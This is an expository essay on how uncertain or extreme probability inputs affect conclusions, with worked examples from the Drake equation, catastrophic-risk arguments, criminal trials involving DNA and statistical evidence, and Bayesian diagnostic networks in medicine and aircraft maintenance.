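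Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using single numbers for uncertain factors. In their simplest illustration, nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises around a star, and each factor could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor at its average of 0.1 gives a probability of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an expected 100 stars with intelligent life, and the probability of having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies had no intelligent life.

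The expected number is still 100 in the second calculation, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. But the median is only about nine, and a substantial share of combinations produce fewer than one inhabited system. A few combinations of high factors produce thousands, which keeps the average up. For the same reason, replacing Carlsmith's six figures with independent ranges around the same averages would leave his answer at 5.1 per cent. Ranges matter when the question depends on something other than the average of the product, such as the chance of an empty galaxy. They also matter when the uncertainties are connected, as they were for the forecaster unsure whether Trump was a strong candidate.

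For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues first recombined published estimates of each factor. This gave a median of 100 civilisations, but a 30 per cent chance that the expected number was below one. They then used their own ranges, which raised that chance to 52 per cent. The mean was now 27 million and the median 0.32, so the result gives almost no guidance on how many civilisations to expect.

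Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, where Sandberg and colleagues used a distribution with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured this spread, and a reader may reasonably think it too wide. But raising their central guess for the rate by a factor of ten billion had little effect, and with every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of fewer than one civilisation was still 41 per cent. Their conclusion that an apparently empty galaxy should not surprise us holds under a wide range of assumptions about the factors, and does not require an accurate estimate of the number of civilisations.

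### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a carefully chosen range covers only the errors that its author thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider reports that put the probability of a catastrophe at, for instance, one in a billion. Such a figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability that readers want is

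P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. This possibility adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the published estimate. Refining the safety report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would lower the total by only about a tenth of one per cent. Nearly all the estimated risk now comes from multiplying two rough guesses, so an error in either one changes the total almost in proportion.

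A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examined an argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would not turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Its conclusion, reached in about thirty steps, was that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent.

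That argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets perished, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis nevertheless put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. A flaw in an argument for safety does not mean that the danger is real, and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is the number people know least about. Ord and colleagues concede this, but they argue that, with billions of lives at stake, nobody should assume this probability is very small without giving reasons.

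The correction has little effect on ordinary probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound changes an estimate of 10 per cent by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The correction dominates only when an estimate is close to 0 or 1. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster there. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify acting on that number without the correction.

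### Several routes, and distance from the threshold

The best remedy that Ord and colleagues found was in Mangano's own work. He and Steven Giddings gave three successive reasons why black holes made in the accelerator would not consume the Earth. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that they grow too slowly to matter.

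Any one of these three reasons is enough. Suppose each had a 0.10 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. All three would then fail with probability 0.001. If the true chance were 0.20 each, this would rise to 0.008, and the probability that at least one reason holds would drop only from 0.999 to 0.992. For most purposes, that is a robust conclusion. But when the whole planet is at stake, the relevant number is the chance that all three fail. That chance is the product of the three individual chances, so doubling each of them makes it eight times larger.

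When an event could happen by several separate routes, its forecast probability does not depend much on any one estimate, provided the routes are real. A long list of supposed routes can inflate a probability, just as a long list of requirements can shrink it. Ten routes at 7 per cent each, treated as independent, give a 52 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring many steps, but one of his reviewers argued that it is survival that requires many things to go right. If survival needs six things and a cautious forecaster gives each 90 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

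A forecast that rests on a single chain can still be good enough if it is far from the probability at which the user would act. In a six-step chain, the true answer is about 3 times the forecast if every step's true probability is 20 per cent higher than estimated, and just over a quarter of the forecast if every one is 20 per cent lower. Carlsmith's 5 per cent would justify precautions for someone who acts on any risk above 1 per cent, even if the probability of every premise were ten points too high. Someone whose threshold is 10 per cent could not decide from it, and it would not persuade the reviewer who arrived at 0.4 per cent. Silver's two figures for Trump, 2 per cent and about 12 per cent, both made him unlikely to win the nomination. But a gambler offered odds of 20 to 1, who breaks even at just under 5 per cent, would bet on Trump at 12 per cent and decline at 2 per cent.

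## Legal proof: multiplied likelihood ratios and very small numbers

Most steps in a forecast have probabilities between 10 and 95 per cent, so a realistic error in one step changes the answer by a modest factor. Courts sometimes hear much smaller numbers. An expert may testify that one person in a billion has a certain DNA profile, and the jurors must combine this with the other evidence. Mortera and Dawid (2008) warn in *Probability and evidence* that fallacies are common in legal reasoning even when people agree on the probabilities.

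A juror multiplies the prior odds of guilt (the odds before hearing the evidence) by the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence, taking the earlier items as known. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and two items have ratios of 50 and 200, the final odds are 10 to 1. If both ratios should have been half as large, the correct final odds are 2.5 to 1.

If guilt would make the evidence almost certain, the likelihood ratio is roughly one divided by the probability of that evidence if the defendant is innocent. An expert who puts that probability at one in a million therefore gets a ratio of about a million. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the expert's estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the ratio is a thousand times too large. One in a million is an extreme input like those discussed earlier, and here its full error in log-odds carries over to the conclusion.

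### The laboratory's error rate

Suppose the police search a database and find one person whose profile matches DNA from a crime scene. Without the match, the odds that this person left the DNA would be 1 to 1,000. A randomly chosen person would have a one in a billion chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio is a billion and the odds become a million to one.

But a laboratory can also report a match between two profiles that differ, because someone swapped the samples, contaminated them or misread the results. Let r be the probability of a random match and f the probability of a false report when the profiles differ. If the laboratory always detects a true match, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is

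1 / (r + f(1−r))

With f at one in a thousand, the ratio is just under 1,000 and the odds fall to about even. The one-in-a-billion figure then hardly matters, because raising it to one in a million would lower the ratio by only about 0.1 per cent.

The table gives the final odds for two different priors, with r at one in a billion throughout.

| False-match rate | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 2 to 1 |
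|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 to 1 | 2,000,000,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 20,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 200 to 1 |

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which suggests convicting only at odds of 10 to 1 or more. Others have said ninety-nine guilty people instead of ten. If the prior odds are 2 to 1, the match meets both standards at every error rate in the table, so the conclusion is robust. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the match meets even Blackstone's standard only when the error rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

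Twenty years ago, estimates of the overall error rate ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The relevant rate in a particular case may be lower, because it includes only mistakes that could have produced that match. An accidental swap of two samples is less likely, for instance, if different laboratories processed them years apart.

Such mistakes have sent people to prison. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the attacker's, and the resulting mixed profile looked like Durham's. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

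### The couple in the yellow car

In June 1964, someone pushed a woman down in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses saw a young white woman with a blond ponytail run away, and one saw her leave in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Janet and Malcolm Collins fitted the description. At their trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain how to multiply probabilities, but supplied the probabilities himself: 1/10 for a partly yellow car, 1/4 for a man with a moustache, 1/10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1/3 for a blonde, 1/10 for a Black man with a beard and 1/1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million, but he told the jury that the real chance was "something like one in a billion".

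The California Supreme Court overturned Malcolm's conviction in *People v. Collins* (Sullivan, 1968). Janet had not appealed. Sullivan explained for the majority that the prosecutor had produced no evidence for any of the six numbers and none that the characteristics were independent. Most bearded men also have moustaches, so the calculation counted nearly the same fact twice. Dropping the moustache from the calculation gives 1 in 3 million.

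That correction is small compared with the mistake in interpreting the result. The prosecutor treated 1 in 12 million as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, when it was at best the chance that a random couple would fit the description. In an appendix, Sullivan worked out how likely it was that a second couple fitted it too. If N couples could have been at the scene, the expected number that fit is λ = N/12,000,000. Given that at least one couple fits, the probability that there is another is very nearly

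1 − λ/(e^λ − 1)

For 12 million couples this is about 0.42, hardly the near-certainty of guilt that the jury had heard about.

The court's figure is fragile. It assumes 12 million couples, which is more than the number of people who then lived in Los Angeles County, although one person could belong to several possible couples, and Sullivan conceded that nobody could determine the true number. With 3 million couples, the probability of a second match drops to 0.12. With 12 million couples and the moustache left out of the calculation, it rises to 0.93. The ruling does not depend on which probability is right. Even at the lowest, the expected number of other matching couples is 0.25, so the description alone would give odds of only about 4 to 1 that the Collinses were guilty, far too low for a criminal conviction. Other evidence, such as their whereabouts that morning, could have raised the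 odds, and the jury should have been weighing it.

The prosecutor also assumed that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly. Sullivan argued that no one can quantify human error, so any calculation of the probability of guilt must leave it out. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting the probability of error to zero, as it did with laboratory error. The difficulty of quantifying human error is a better reason to keep such calculations from juries than to do them without an error term.

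### Two deaths in one family

Assuming independence caused a similar problem in the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained infant deaths) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. That number is the square of 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death in a household with no smokers, at least one wage earner and a mother over 26.

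Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. If a first cot death makes a second ten times as likely, the figure becomes 1 in 7.3 million. The starting rate was also much lower than the rate across all families in the same study, which was about 1 in 1,300. Using the rate for all families and the same factor of ten gives about 1 in 170,000.

None of these figures is the probability that Clark was innocent. Double infant murders are also very rare, so the jury needed to know whether they were rarer than double cot deaths. The mathematician Ray Hill (2004), in *Multiple Sudden Infant Deaths*, estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by between 4.5 and 9 to 1. Without any medical evidence about the two boys, those odds would make natural deaths 82 to 90 per cent likely. Hill's odds rest on rates that are hard to measure,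 and if they were too high by a factor of ten, murder would be the more likely explanation. They are still a much better guide than 1 in 73 million, which leaves out the probability of double murder.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had not disclosed the results of bacterial tests on one of the boys.

### Fourteen incidents on a nurse's shifts

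Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, received a life sentence in 2003. An appeal the following year left her convicted of seven murders and three attempted murders. The statistical evidence covered three hospital wards, where she had worked 201 of the 1,734 shifts studied. Of the 27 deaths and emergencies classed as incidents, 14 had occurred on her shifts. The law psychologist Henk Elffers told the court that the chance of such a coincidence was 1 in 342 million.

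Elffers had calculated a p-value for each ward, the probability of at least as many incidents on de Berk's shifts as occurred if only chance were at work. At the children's hospital, she had been present at all eight incidents. The probability of this was about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied it by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because his analysis there had not started with her as a suspect, and got about 1 in 335,000. The p-values for the other two wards were about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14, and he multiplied all three results together.

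A product of p-values is not itself a p-value. An unremarkable nurse with a p-value of 0.5 on each of twenty wards would have a product of about one in a million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, point out that multiplying p-values makes nurses look more suspicious simply because they have worked in several hospitals. Fisher's method, a standard correction for combining p-values, turns Elffers's product into about 1 in 1.6 million. When Gill and colleagues instead pooled all the shifts and kept his other assumptions, they got 1 in 3.8 million.

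The most important assumption was that every innocent nurse has the same chance of an incident on every shift. Medical specialists told Gill and colleagues that nurses are interchangeable in this respect, but nursing staff disagreed. Some nurses call a doctor sooner than others, and an incident starts with that call. Nurses also said that dying patients tend to die on the shifts of nurses they feel comfortable with.

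Gill and colleagues therefore let the incident rate vary from nurse to nurse, following an exponential distribution. If an average nurse would expect m incidents over the same number of shifts, the probability of at least k is (m/(1+m))^k. Here m is 201 × 27/1,734, or 3.13, and k is 14. The probability is (3.13/4.13)^14, or about 0.021, so about 1 in 49 innocent nurses who worked as many shifts would have at least 14 incidents.

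They describe this much variation as modest, which is debatable, because it implies that in two thirds of all pairs of nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate. The next table shows how the result changes with less variation.

| Assumption about innocent nurses | Chance of at least 14 incidents |
|---|---|
| Identical rates, total of 27 incidents held fixed | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Identical rates, total free to vary | 1 in 183,000 |
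| Rates half as spread out as in the exponential model | 1 in 720 |
| Exponential model | 1 in 49 |

Nobody had measured how much nurses differ, so we can't tell which of the last three rows is closest to the truth. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) puts the chance as high as 1 in 25. None of these figures is a probability of innocence, because they don't account for how rare murderous nurses are.

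The 1 in 9 million figure was equally sensitive to errors in the data. The investigators had no formal definition of an incident and relied partly on the memories of people who knew de Berk was the suspect. At the children's hospital, none of the 887 shifts without de Berk had a recorded incident. Gill and colleagues calculated how the figure would change if people had forgotten a few. One missing incident changes it to 1 in 1.1 million, four to 1 in 30,000, and eight, fewer than one for every hundred of those shifts, to 1 in 1,900.

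*On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2007) describes a court's choice between a very simple model, which gives precise answers of limited relevance, and a broader Bayesian model, which uses much more of the evidence but gives far less precise answers. Two of the researchers had been expert witnesses for the defence.

Although the appeal court said it had not relied on statistics, Gill and colleagues explain that it required convincing proof of only one or two murders and accepted the others partly because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts were "very improbable". The verdict depended heavily on the first case, in which toxicologists had found apparent signs of poisoning. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) identifies the collapse of that evidence as the key to de Berk's exoneration in 2010. It also reports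 that medical experts had classed some incidents as suspicious explicitly because she was there, so the roster figures and the medical opinions were not independent evidence.

### Two programs and one plastic bag

DNA laboratories use software to interpret mixtures, samples containing DNA from more than one person. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis that a particular person contributed to the mixture and the hypothesis that the person did not. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a federal drugs case in which two leading programs analysed the same item. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the man had not contributed. TrueAllele gave a ratio of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of the hypothesis that he had, depending on the reference population.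 Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, traced the gap to small differences in modelling, in the estimated proportions of the mixture and in the faintest signal each program used.

Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, members of the group behind STRmix, replied in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023) that the programs had received different data. The instrument displays DNA fragments as peaks, and the laboratory had discarded any peak below a height of 40 units before running STRmix, whereas TrueAllele's cut-off was about 10. Kalafut and colleagues reran STRmix with lower cut-offs and with a third contributor, which they considered unnecessary.

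| Program | Lowest peak used | Contributors assumed | Ratio against the man's having contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, in the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix, rerun | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
| STRmix, rerun | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| STRmix, rerun | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| TrueAllele | about 10 | not given | 1.2 to 16.7 million |

Every run favours excluding the man, and Kalafut and colleagues say that an expert looking at the peaks would exclude him without any software. The conclusion that the DNA favours exclusion is therefore robust. But anyone combining the DNA with other evidence also needs the size of the ratio, which varies widely between runs. If fingerprints and testimony had already made the odds 10 to 1 that the man's DNA was on the bag, a ratio of 4 against would leave them at 2.5 to 1 in favour. A ratio of 24 would make them about 2.4 to 1 against, and one of 125,000 would all but rule him out.

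Thompson recommends rerunning the software with different cut-offs to test robustness. Kalafut and colleagues strongly oppose this in casework because it gives the analyst several likelihood ratios with no way to tell which is best, and the analyst may be tempted to choose the most convenient. They are right that a rerun cannot show which cut-off is correct. But it can show a court how much the ratio depends on the cut-off, and a laboratory could avoid the temptation by deciding in advance which cut-off will produce its main result.

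The programs sometimes also disagree about whether the evidence supports a match. Kalafut and colleagues mention *New York v. Hillary*, in which STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of a match with scrapings from a victim's fingernails. TrueAllele's developer said in an email that his program had found no statistical support for a match. In a test on 48 mock samples, the two programs agreed on whether the evidence was supportive, unsupportive or inconclusive in about 91 per cent of 152 comparisons. Other pairs of programs can agree more closely. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix and the open-source EuroForMix generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other.

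*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's final review of these methods, published in December 2024, calls this kind of software the best tool available but says that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on the analyst's models and assumptions, and different analysts may reasonably assign different ratios to the same sample. The review also warns against applying overall reliability figures to a particular case. It says a laboratory should instead show how the program performs on known samples as complex as the one in question.

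American courts have mostly asked whether the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), the Third Circuit held that TrueAllele is reliable enough, and noted that the Sixth Circuit had said the same of STRmix. A district court reached the opposite result in 2025 on the facts of its case. According to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, the judge excluded DNA from a comforter that six relatives had used, partly because the laboratory had not shown that it could handle such a complex mixture. The judge's reasoning is close to the case-by-case test that Butler and colleagues recommend.

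### Modelling a whole case

A Bayesian network can represent a whole case, not just the one item of evidence that a single likelihood ratio covers. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case Using Bayesian Networks*, by Norman Fenton and colleagues, presents one for a Dutch murder case. An analyst can test such a network by varying its subjective probabilities over the whole range that a reasonable prosecutor or defender might choose.

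Suppose the preferred numbers give a probability of guilt of 0.75, and no choice within those ranges takes it below 0.55 or above 0.90. A court that convicts only at 0.95 or more would acquit every time, so the acquittal is robust even though the probability varies widely. But varying the numbers does not test the diagram. If the diagram leaves out an important explanation of the evidence, all of these calculations will leave it out too.

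### Proving each element and proving the whole

Suppose a claimant in a civil case must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. The usual standard requires a claim to be more likely true than not. If each element has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the claimant has proved each one, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen (1977) emphasized this conjunction problem in *The Probable and the Provable*, where he argued that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability.

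One reply is that elements are rarely independent. Two elements that each have a probability of 0.7 can have a joint probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and evidence that the defendant was careless often also supports the claim about causation. This dependence makes the problem less common but doesn't remove it.

A court could also apply the standard of proof to the whole claim. Five independent, equally probable elements would then need a probability of about 0.87 each for the claim to reach 0.5. Dividing an element into two does not change the probability of the whole if the probabilities are right, which answers some critics' complaint that this approach penalises claims with many elements. Its sensitivity to small errors is a more serious problem. Lowering each of the five probabilities from 0.87 to 0.82 reduces the joint probability from 0.50 to 0.37, which reverses any verdict near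 the threshold. A court that judged each element separately would reach the same verdict in both cases, because 0.82 and 0.87 are both well above 0.5. Its verdicts would be less sensitive to such errors, but it would sometimes find for claimants who are probably wrong.

Edward Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, suggests comparing the claimant's account with each rival account separately. In the example, the claimant's account has a probability of 0.49, the two accounts on which only one element is true have 0.21 each, and the account on which neither is true has 0.09, so the claimant wins. But when the elements are independent and each has a probability above 0.5, the combination in which all of them are true is always more probable than any other single combination. With ten elements at 0.6 each, the claimant would win even though the probability that all ten are true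 is only 0.006. The result depends on whether the defendant may group several alternatives together, and Cheng's rule needs a further principle for deciding when that is fair. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo (2019), in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics*, avoid the arithmetic by having courts ask which side's explanation is better overall. This fits what jurors seem to do, although it is hard to say how much better an explanation must be in a criminal trial.

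Cohen's best-known argument against the probabilistic view concerns a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The probability that any given spectator sneaked in is 0.501, yet hardly anyone thinks that the organisers should win a lawsuit against a spectator chosen at random. Martin Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, proposes that evidence must make innocence abnormal, meaning that innocence would require an explanation. If an honest-seeming eyewitness names the wrong spectator, something must have gone wrong, such as poor light or a lie, whereas no explanation is needed if the randomly chosen spectator turns out to have paid. Combining several elements that each have this kind of support does not weaken it, so the conjunction problem does not arise.

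On Smith's view, replacing 1 in 342 million with 1 in 49 would not by itself decide whether de Berk's judges could convict her on the shift records. They would still have had to judge whether the toxicologists were right about the first death, and a mistake about that would have been just as damaging.

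## Medical diagnosis and treatment: noisy inputs and decision thresholds

Researchers can test how sensitive a Bayesian network's medical diagnoses are to errors in its probabilities. They add random errors to the probabilities, run the same patients through the network again and compare the diagnoses. The results have seemed to conflict, partly because researchers added the errors and measured success in different ways.

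### Two kinds of noise in one network

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 1991) examines a network that covers 63 diseases of the lymph system and more than 100 symptoms. With the expert's original probabilities, Pathfinder ranked the correct disease first in 59 of 60 classic cases with known diagnoses.

In their first study, presented in 1990, Ng and Abramson added random noise with an average of zero to every conditional probability, then rescaled each set of probabilities to sum to one. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005, or half a percentage point, lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 98 to 90 per cent. This surprised them, because decision analysts usually find that small and even medium-sized changes to the inputs leave the best decision unchanged, a pattern known as a flat maximum.

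After discussing the result with colleagues, they repeated the study, this time leaving probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged and adding the noise to the log-odds of the others. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses in 300 runs at each noise level.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Added to the probability | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 90 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 88 | 96 |
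| 0.05 | 71 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 61 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 90 |

The errors in the two columns differ in size. Adding 0.25 to a probability of 0.50 gives 0.75, while adding 0.25 to its log-odds gives only 0.56. But this difference can't explain the top row, because an error of 0.005 in a probability near 0.50 shifts the log-odds by only 0.02, and much larger shifts did little harm in the second study. The damage in the first study must have come from probabilities at or near 0 and 1. Adding 0.005 makes a one-in-a-thousand symptom six times as common and an impossible one possible. Because Ng and Abramson made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the damage came from each.

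They concluded that Pathfinder has a flat maximum after all. But their evidence covers a narrow range, since 0.25 in log-odds is only about one deciban, and an expert's errors could easily be several times larger.

### A forgiving measure of success

In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996), Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues tried far larger errors in networks for diseases of the liver and bile ducts, and still found only modest reductions in diagnostic performance. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues described the noise experiment and tried to explain its result in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996).

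They extracted three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, from a larger one. They then added noise separately to three kinds of input: the initial probability of each disease, the "link" probability that a disease produces a given finding, and the "leak" probability that the finding appears without any of the causes in the network. The noise had a standard deviation of 10, 20 or 30 decibans, so a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, a hundred or a thousand. They made ten noisy versions of each network for each combination of input kind and noise level. Because they had too few real patients, they generated artificial ones from the full network and revealed the findings in five phases, from the symptoms a patient might mention to the results of a biopsy.

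They measured performance by the average probability that a network gave to the truth about whether a patient had a disease. With all the findings and no noise, the average was 0.978. Noise lowered it only modestly, except that the average fell sharply when errors in the initial or leak probabilities reached 30 decibans. Errors in the links made the networks miss more diseases, because an uncertain link, on average, weakens the evidence from a finding. Errors in the leaks exaggerated the evidence and led to more false alarms.

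One of the two explanations Henrion and colleagues gave is that many of the correct answers were close to 0 or 1, where noise changes a probability very little, as Chan and Darwiche's bound implies. They calculated that noise of three decibans in a final probability changes its average by at most about 0.02, and by almost nothing near 0 or 1.

Henrion and colleagues' other explanation is that symmetric noise doesn't matter when we average over many cases. Suppose 70 per cent of the patients with certain findings have a disease. Program A gives every one of these patients a probability of 0.70. Program B is much noisier and gives half of them, chosen at random, a probability of 1 and the other half 0.40. Program A's score, the average probability it gives to the truth, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Program B's probabilities also average 0.70, so its score is also 0.58.

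It would matter to the patients. The next table applies two other measures to the same programs.

| Measure | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the truth | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average squared error | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Correct verdicts, if the doctor diagnoses the disease above 0.50 | 70% | 50% |

Program B's verdicts are no better than coin tosses. A third program that gave every patient a 100% probability of having the disease would score 0.70 on the first measure, higher than both, so noise that pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 can raise the score. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can favour noisy networks, and they recommend trying other measures. They also warn that networks may be more sensitive if they are used for prediction, or if their causes combine differently than in the networks they tested, where each disease could produce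 a finding independently of the others.

### Changes in the ranking

Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argued that researchers should examine the ranking of possible causes instead of their average probabilities. They tested three networks for finding faults in airplane systems. A mechanic uses the ranking to decide which part to check first, so a change in the ranking changes what the mechanic does.

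Haiqin Wang's *Building Bayesian Networks* (2004) describes a case in which the two most suspect parts had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.29. Across a hundred versions of the network with five decibans of noise, their average probabilities were 0.35 and 0.28. Although the averages kept the same order, the part that had been most suspect lost first place in at least half of the versions and dropped three places or more in at least a tenth of them.

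This fragility arises because most airplane parts have a starting failure probability below one in 100,000, and once something has gone wrong, the network has to compare several of these tiny numbers, as the engineer did with the two pressure gauges. Suppose that exactly one part has failed and that the failure rates of the top two parts have independent errors of one deciban each. The second part will then rank above the first about one time in six. With errors of five decibans, this will happen 42 per cent of the time.

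In one of Wang's networks, adding one deciban of noise to the failure rates moved the top-ranked part down by about one place on average. Adding ten decibans to the network's other conditional probabilities caused an average change of less than one place. Another of the three networks was much less sensitive to its failure rates. Henrion and colleagues had found that their networks were most sensitive to the links, so there seems to be no general rule about which kind of input needs the most care.

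Kipersztok and Wang also objected to the size of the earlier noise. Once the standard deviation exceeds ten decibans, most of the noisy probabilities end up near 0 or 1. An error of 30 decibans turns a probability of 0.01 into 0.91, which is a larger error than any competent expert would make. This objection only slightly weakens the claim of robustness, since a network that tolerates absurdly large errors should also tolerate realistic ones. The objection to averages is more serious. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues point out that later analyses of real networks, which varied one input at a time, found some very high sensitivities.

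Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, tested the averaging problem directly. Their main network, Hepar II, covers 11 liver diseases with 70 variables, and they had the records of 699 real patients. When they repeated Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, the average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise. They think this happened because noise tends to raise the initial probabilities of rare diseases. But in the handful of individual patients they examined, noise changed the order of the most likely diseases.

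They therefore counted how often the network ranked the correct disease first, and did the same for seven smaller medical networks. Accuracy fell as the noise increased in all eight, but noise below about two decibans had very little effect. This is probably the best evidence that diagnostic networks tolerate small errors, because it comes from real patients and counts correct diagnoses. But accuracy is an average over patients, so it could stay steady even if the noise corrected some diagnoses and spoiled others.

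The direction of the errors mattered too. Oniśko and Druzdzel simulated overconfident experts by making the largest probability in each set larger and the smallest smaller, and underconfident experts by doing the opposite. Overconfidence did the least harm and underconfidence the most, with symmetric noise in between. A likely reason is that overconfidence doesn't change which outcome in each set is most probable, while underconfidence can. The result applies only to rankings. Exaggerated probabilities would be a greater risk for a doctor who compares the network's probability with a threshold.

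### Rounding, and the trouble with zero

Experts often give probabilities in round numbers. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy* (2011), Oniśko and Druzdzel also studied how this affects accuracy. They rounded all 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II to coarser and coarser scales, until every probability was either 0 or 1. They then repeated the test after replacing each zero created by the rounding with a tiny positive number such as 0.001.

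| Values allowed | Share of inputs rounded to zero | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, … 1 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, … 1 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, … 1 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0, 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to the nearest tenth halves the accuracy, but replacing the zeros with small probabilities restores almost all of it. If a disease occasionally causes a symptom, a probability of zero for that symptom rules out the disease in every patient who has it, while a probability of 0.001 only counts heavily against the disease.

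Oniśko and Druzdzel say that rounding barely affected accuracy once they had replaced the zeros. That is fair for rounding to tenths or fifths, but on the coarsest scale accuracy fell from 59.5 to 47.9 per cent, which means that about 80 more of the 699 patients would have the wrong disease at the top of the list. Even so, the network kept four fifths of its accuracy when every cause either almost always or almost never produced its effect. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from knowing which findings point to which diseases.

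### The treatment threshold

A doctor can't decide whether to treat from a ranking alone. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the idea of a treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold model revisited* describes their calculation, which compares the four outcomes of treating or not treating a patient with or without the disease.

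Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H the harm it does to a patient who does not. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from treating is

pB − (1−p)H

The gain is zero when pB = (1−p)H, so the threshold is

p* = H / (H + B)

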